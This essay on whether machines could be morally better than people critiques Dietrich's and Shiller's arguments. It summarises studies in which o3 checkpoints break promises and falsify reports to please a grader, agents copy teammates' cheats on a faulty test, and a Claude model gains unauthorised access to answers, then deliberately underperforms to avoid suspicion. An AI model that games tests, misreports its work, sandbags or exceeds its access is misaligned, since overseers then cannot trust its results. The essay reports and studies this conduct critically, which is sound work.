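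Researchers have tried to use dilemmas such as the trolley problem as moral tests for machines. Philosophers devised that problem to examine why an act with terrible foreseeable consequences might sometimes be permissible, and it doesn't provide correct answers to score a machine against. Polling the public doesn't provide them either. *Moral Dilemmas for Moral Machines* (2022) discusses the Moral Machine, a Massachusetts Institute of Technology project that asked people whom a driverless car should spare in a crash. The replies show what people would accept, but researchers often present them as if they showed what is right.

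LaCroix and Luccioni may go too far in calling a moral test impossible, since some acts are clearly wrong and a test could count them. A driving test can catch people who run red lights even though it can't identify the most considerate driver. But the moral version of the argument needs machines that are *better* than people, and a score based on human opinion is a poor guide to that, because a machine that disagrees with the majority loses marks whether its morals are worse or better. Dietrich predicts that moral machines would know slavery was wrong as soon as they considered it, but in a society that accepted slavery, a test based on public opinion would have marked that answer wrong.

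He also proposes building our best moral theories into the machines, but concedes that the machines would not know whether an act is right because of its results or because of the kind of act it is. These two views can lead to different answers about whether to push the man in the footbridge dilemma. Developers would have to choose one view or leave the choice to training, which has already given some chatbots a stronger preference for inaction than people have.

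### Innocence without motives

Deep Blue never cheated, sulked or gloated, but it also never wanted to beat Kasparov. Avoiding those vices was not a virtue in a machine with no desire to win, just as keeping secrets does not make a filing cabinet discreet when it has no urge to gossip.

Cruelty, greed and envy are motives, meaning lasting tendencies to pursue some outcome, whether or not the machine feels anything. Deep Blue had only one goal, which its programmers chose, so it had no conflicting goals. It would have behaved well whether or not virtues can be separated from vices, so its good behaviour is not evidence either way.

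A general machine would need something more like motives. Damasio's patients, who felt little and could hardly choose between two appointments, suggest that people without motives struggle to make even simple decisions. A machine that works alone for days has to keep pursuing some outcomes and give up others, even when nobody has told it which. The question of whether a machine could have human virtues without human vices arises only for machines of this kind.

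### Whether sympathy and consciousness come free

Dietrich thinks that intelligence alone does not make anyone good, since many intelligent people are evil. Moral machines would also need sympathy, which is a feeling and so requires consciousness. He argues that a machine with human-level intelligence would almost certainly be conscious, because people are machines with that level of intelligence and they are conscious.

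People are also intelligent machines that digest food, and nobody expects an intelligent computer to do that. Consciousness may well be more closely tied to intelligence than digestion is, but that claim needs an argument. Dietrich is poorly placed to give one, because he says in the same passage that we are clueless about what produces consciousness. In their later paper, Dietrich and colleagues reject claiming, before there is evidence, either that AI must be conscious or that it cannot be.

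Sympathy is supposed to come from what Dietrich calls the Copernican turn. A child learns that other people have hopes and fears like its own, and reasons that since the child itself matters, they matter too. Dietrich thinks a machine would complete this turn instantly and extend it to everyone.

He describes the turn in two inconsistent ways. When he introduces it, sympathy is one of its ingredients, because he thinks reason alone is not enough. When he comes to build the machines, the turn produces the sympathy. But if a machine needs some sympathy to make the turn, it can't first get its sympathy from the turn. Without sympathy, only the intellectual part of the turn is left, and a good confidence trickster, who knows exactly what a lonely widow hopes for and uses it, already has that part.

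Someone who cares only about how machines behave could stop requiring sympathy and accept reliable good conduct. Neither Dietrich nor Shiller can easily do this. Shiller wants to replace people with creatures whose lives go better, and an unconscious machine's life presumably doesn't go well or badly.

### Training can create bad motives

Recent experiments test the claim that bad motives can arise only through evolution. In reinforcement learning, a grader, usually automated, scores each of a model's attempts at a task. The model could learn to do the task as its developers intended, or to do whatever it predicts the grader will reward, which is called reward-seeking. Both lead to the same behavior whenever the grader rewards what the developers intended.

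In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, a study by Apollo Research and OpenAI, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) found a way to tell whether a model follows its grader or its users. They made two copies of a model and trained each on thousands of invented memos, articles and transcripts. One copy's documents said that the grader preferred one coding style and users preferred another. The other copy's documents reversed the two. If the model follows the grader, each copy will write code in the style its documents said the grader preferred.

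The two preferences must conflict. In early trials, the documents described only one party's wishes, and models tended to assume that everyone else shared them. A model that copied the grader's taste might then have been trying to please users.

The researchers applied the method to four versions of OpenAI's o3, saved at different stages of a capability training run that included no safety training. Across 14 sets of coding tasks, later versions favored the grader more strongly over users, OpenAI's leadership and an invented European law. The results changed comparatively little during training when the documents instead set two of those three alternatives against each other.

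Coding style is morally neutral, so the researchers also tested honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, and could then finish its task only by breaking the promise. According to one copy's documents, the grader rewarded finishing the task by any means, while OpenAI's leadership demanded honesty. The other copy's documents reversed these roles. The table shows how often each copy broke its promise.

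| Version of o3 | Grader said to reward finishing | Grader said to reward honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

A test in which the model could falsify reports showed a similar pattern. The late version could report honestly, but whether it did depended mostly on what it predicted would earn a reward.

These results come from one training run and mostly from short tasks, and they do not show how the released o3 behaves. The model probably learned what lying is from human writing. But the early and late versions had learned from the same writing, so the later training probably caused the increase.

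Dietrich's explanation of human vices also counts against his conclusion about machines. He blames evolution because it selected for survival rather than goodness. A machine can escape natural selection, but reinforcement learning still selects for a high score, which isn't goodness either, and sometimes rewards dishonesty.

### Cheating that spreads

Exposure to agents that misbehave can also change how a model behaves. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments with about 20,000 AI agents, each a model working on a programming problem. One of the tests used to check the code contained an error, so a correct program would always fail it. The instructions forbade writing code just to pass the test and told agents to report a task they could not complete.

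In the first experiment, 7% of agents working alone cheated. In the next, agents worked in teams and could read what their teammates had submitted. Among those who saw that the system had accepted a teammate's cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work.

Catching a cheat did not stop it from influencing other agents. In one experiment, an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents who then saw them still cheated. The influence could also carry over to later problems. After seeing an accepted cheat, 70% of agents cheated on a new problem in the same conversation with no teammates' work in view, compared with 32% of agents who had not seen one.

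Vaid also built networks of 256 agents, each of which could see the work of six neighbours, and planted one cheat in each network. Of the agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the others.

This is weaker evidence about motives than the o3 study. The models' weights stayed fixed, so the experiments show that examples bring out cheating, not that they create a lasting wish to cheat. A teammate's cheat also shows an agent how to pass the faulty test, and some agents may have lacked only that knowledge. But permission seems to matter too. Lone agents cheated in 30 of 68 cases after reading one sentence that said the system accepts any code that passes the visible tests, though it didn't show them how to cheat.

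People follow bad examples too, and for them this may be partly a side effect of learning from others. It was avoidable here, since Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see a cheat that had been accepted.

### Measuring and changing what training produced

A defender of the moral version can answer that trained motives are easier to study and correct than evolved ones. Researchers can copy a model, which they can't do with a person, and give the copies opposite beliefs about what their evaluators reward. They can then see which copy misbehaves, and change the training if they dislike the result.

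There is some evidence for this reply. Højmark and colleagues checked their method on models they had trained to please the grader, the users or OpenAI's leadership, and it mostly identified whom each model had been trained to please. The method also detected the effect of training that rewarded cheating on tests. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained a version of the open model gpt-oss-120b this way. On one feature of coding style, that version's average shift towards the grader was 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the original. Developers might use such measurements as an early warning during training.

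Simple changes to the agents' surroundings can also reduce cheating. In one of Vaid's experiments, 61 of 80 agents cheated after seeing one teammate's cheat. That number fell to 12 when an honest agent posted a warning and to 2 with two warnings. Warnings were much less effective once the system had accepted the cheat. In the large networks, all 3,055 agents followed the rule when they moved on to a second problem.

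However, finding a bad motive is easier than removing it. If developers penalise a reward-seeker for lying, it may learn only that this grader punishes lies. It would then tell the truth on the next test only to get the reward, which is the same motive that led it to lie. Some models also recognise tests of reward-seeking and choose the answer they think the examiners want. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's report on a Claude Mythos model that gained unauthorised access to the correct answers and then deliberately submitted a worse solution, because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks".

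On three of four sets of tasks, the method misjudged the model trained to please users, perhaps because that training had only partly worked. The researchers had to adjust their documents many times to get reliable results, so finding no reward-seeking in a new model might only mean that the documents had failed to change its beliefs. More capable models may also detect planted beliefs.

So developers can detect and reduce some bad motives, which no one could do for Dietrich's langurs. But they have much less control than Shiller assumes. He supposes that people will choose their creations' traits so freely that they could add a gambling problem if they wanted one. OpenAI, by contrast, unintentionally built a model that breaks promises for a reward.

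### Machines that complement people

In 2024 Dietrich and colleagues argued for an aim other than building human-like machines, since there are already plenty of people and little reason to build more. They also objected on moral grounds, because a machine with a human-like psychology could probably suffer and fear death. Creating one out of curiosity would be like having a baby out of boredom, and creating one as a worker would be creating a slave. Dietrich's own sympathetic, conscious machines would face the same dangers.

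The five also doubt that human intelligence is general. They describe an ideal general intelligence as one that can solve any problem it recognises as one, within the limits of its resources and of what is computable. People recognise war and environmental destruction as problems but have not solved them.

There may also be no single best form of human intelligence to copy. Someone who is very good at science may be very poor at caring for others, and nobody is best at everything. Engineers who wanted all the human strengths would have to combine the best of many people, and the authors question whether that combination makes sense. A good judge's detachment and a good nurse's warmth may be incompatible in one character. If so, the strong reading of the argument, in which a machine has every human strength and no human flaw, does not describe a definite machine.

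They would rather build machines that make up for what people do badly, as autopilots do by monitoring a flight for hours. The best ones would be good teammates that can tell when they need help and whom to ask. Building them wouldn't require copying a whole human character, but some of the moral problem remains, because these machines are meant to care about other people's goals as well as their own. Vaid's agents also worked as teammates, and many learned from one another to cheat.

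Dietrich has not entirely given up the older idea. A note in the 2024 paper allows that future machines might be our moral superiors, and even suitable replacements for us. His earlier essays had presented this as a duty, not just a possibility.
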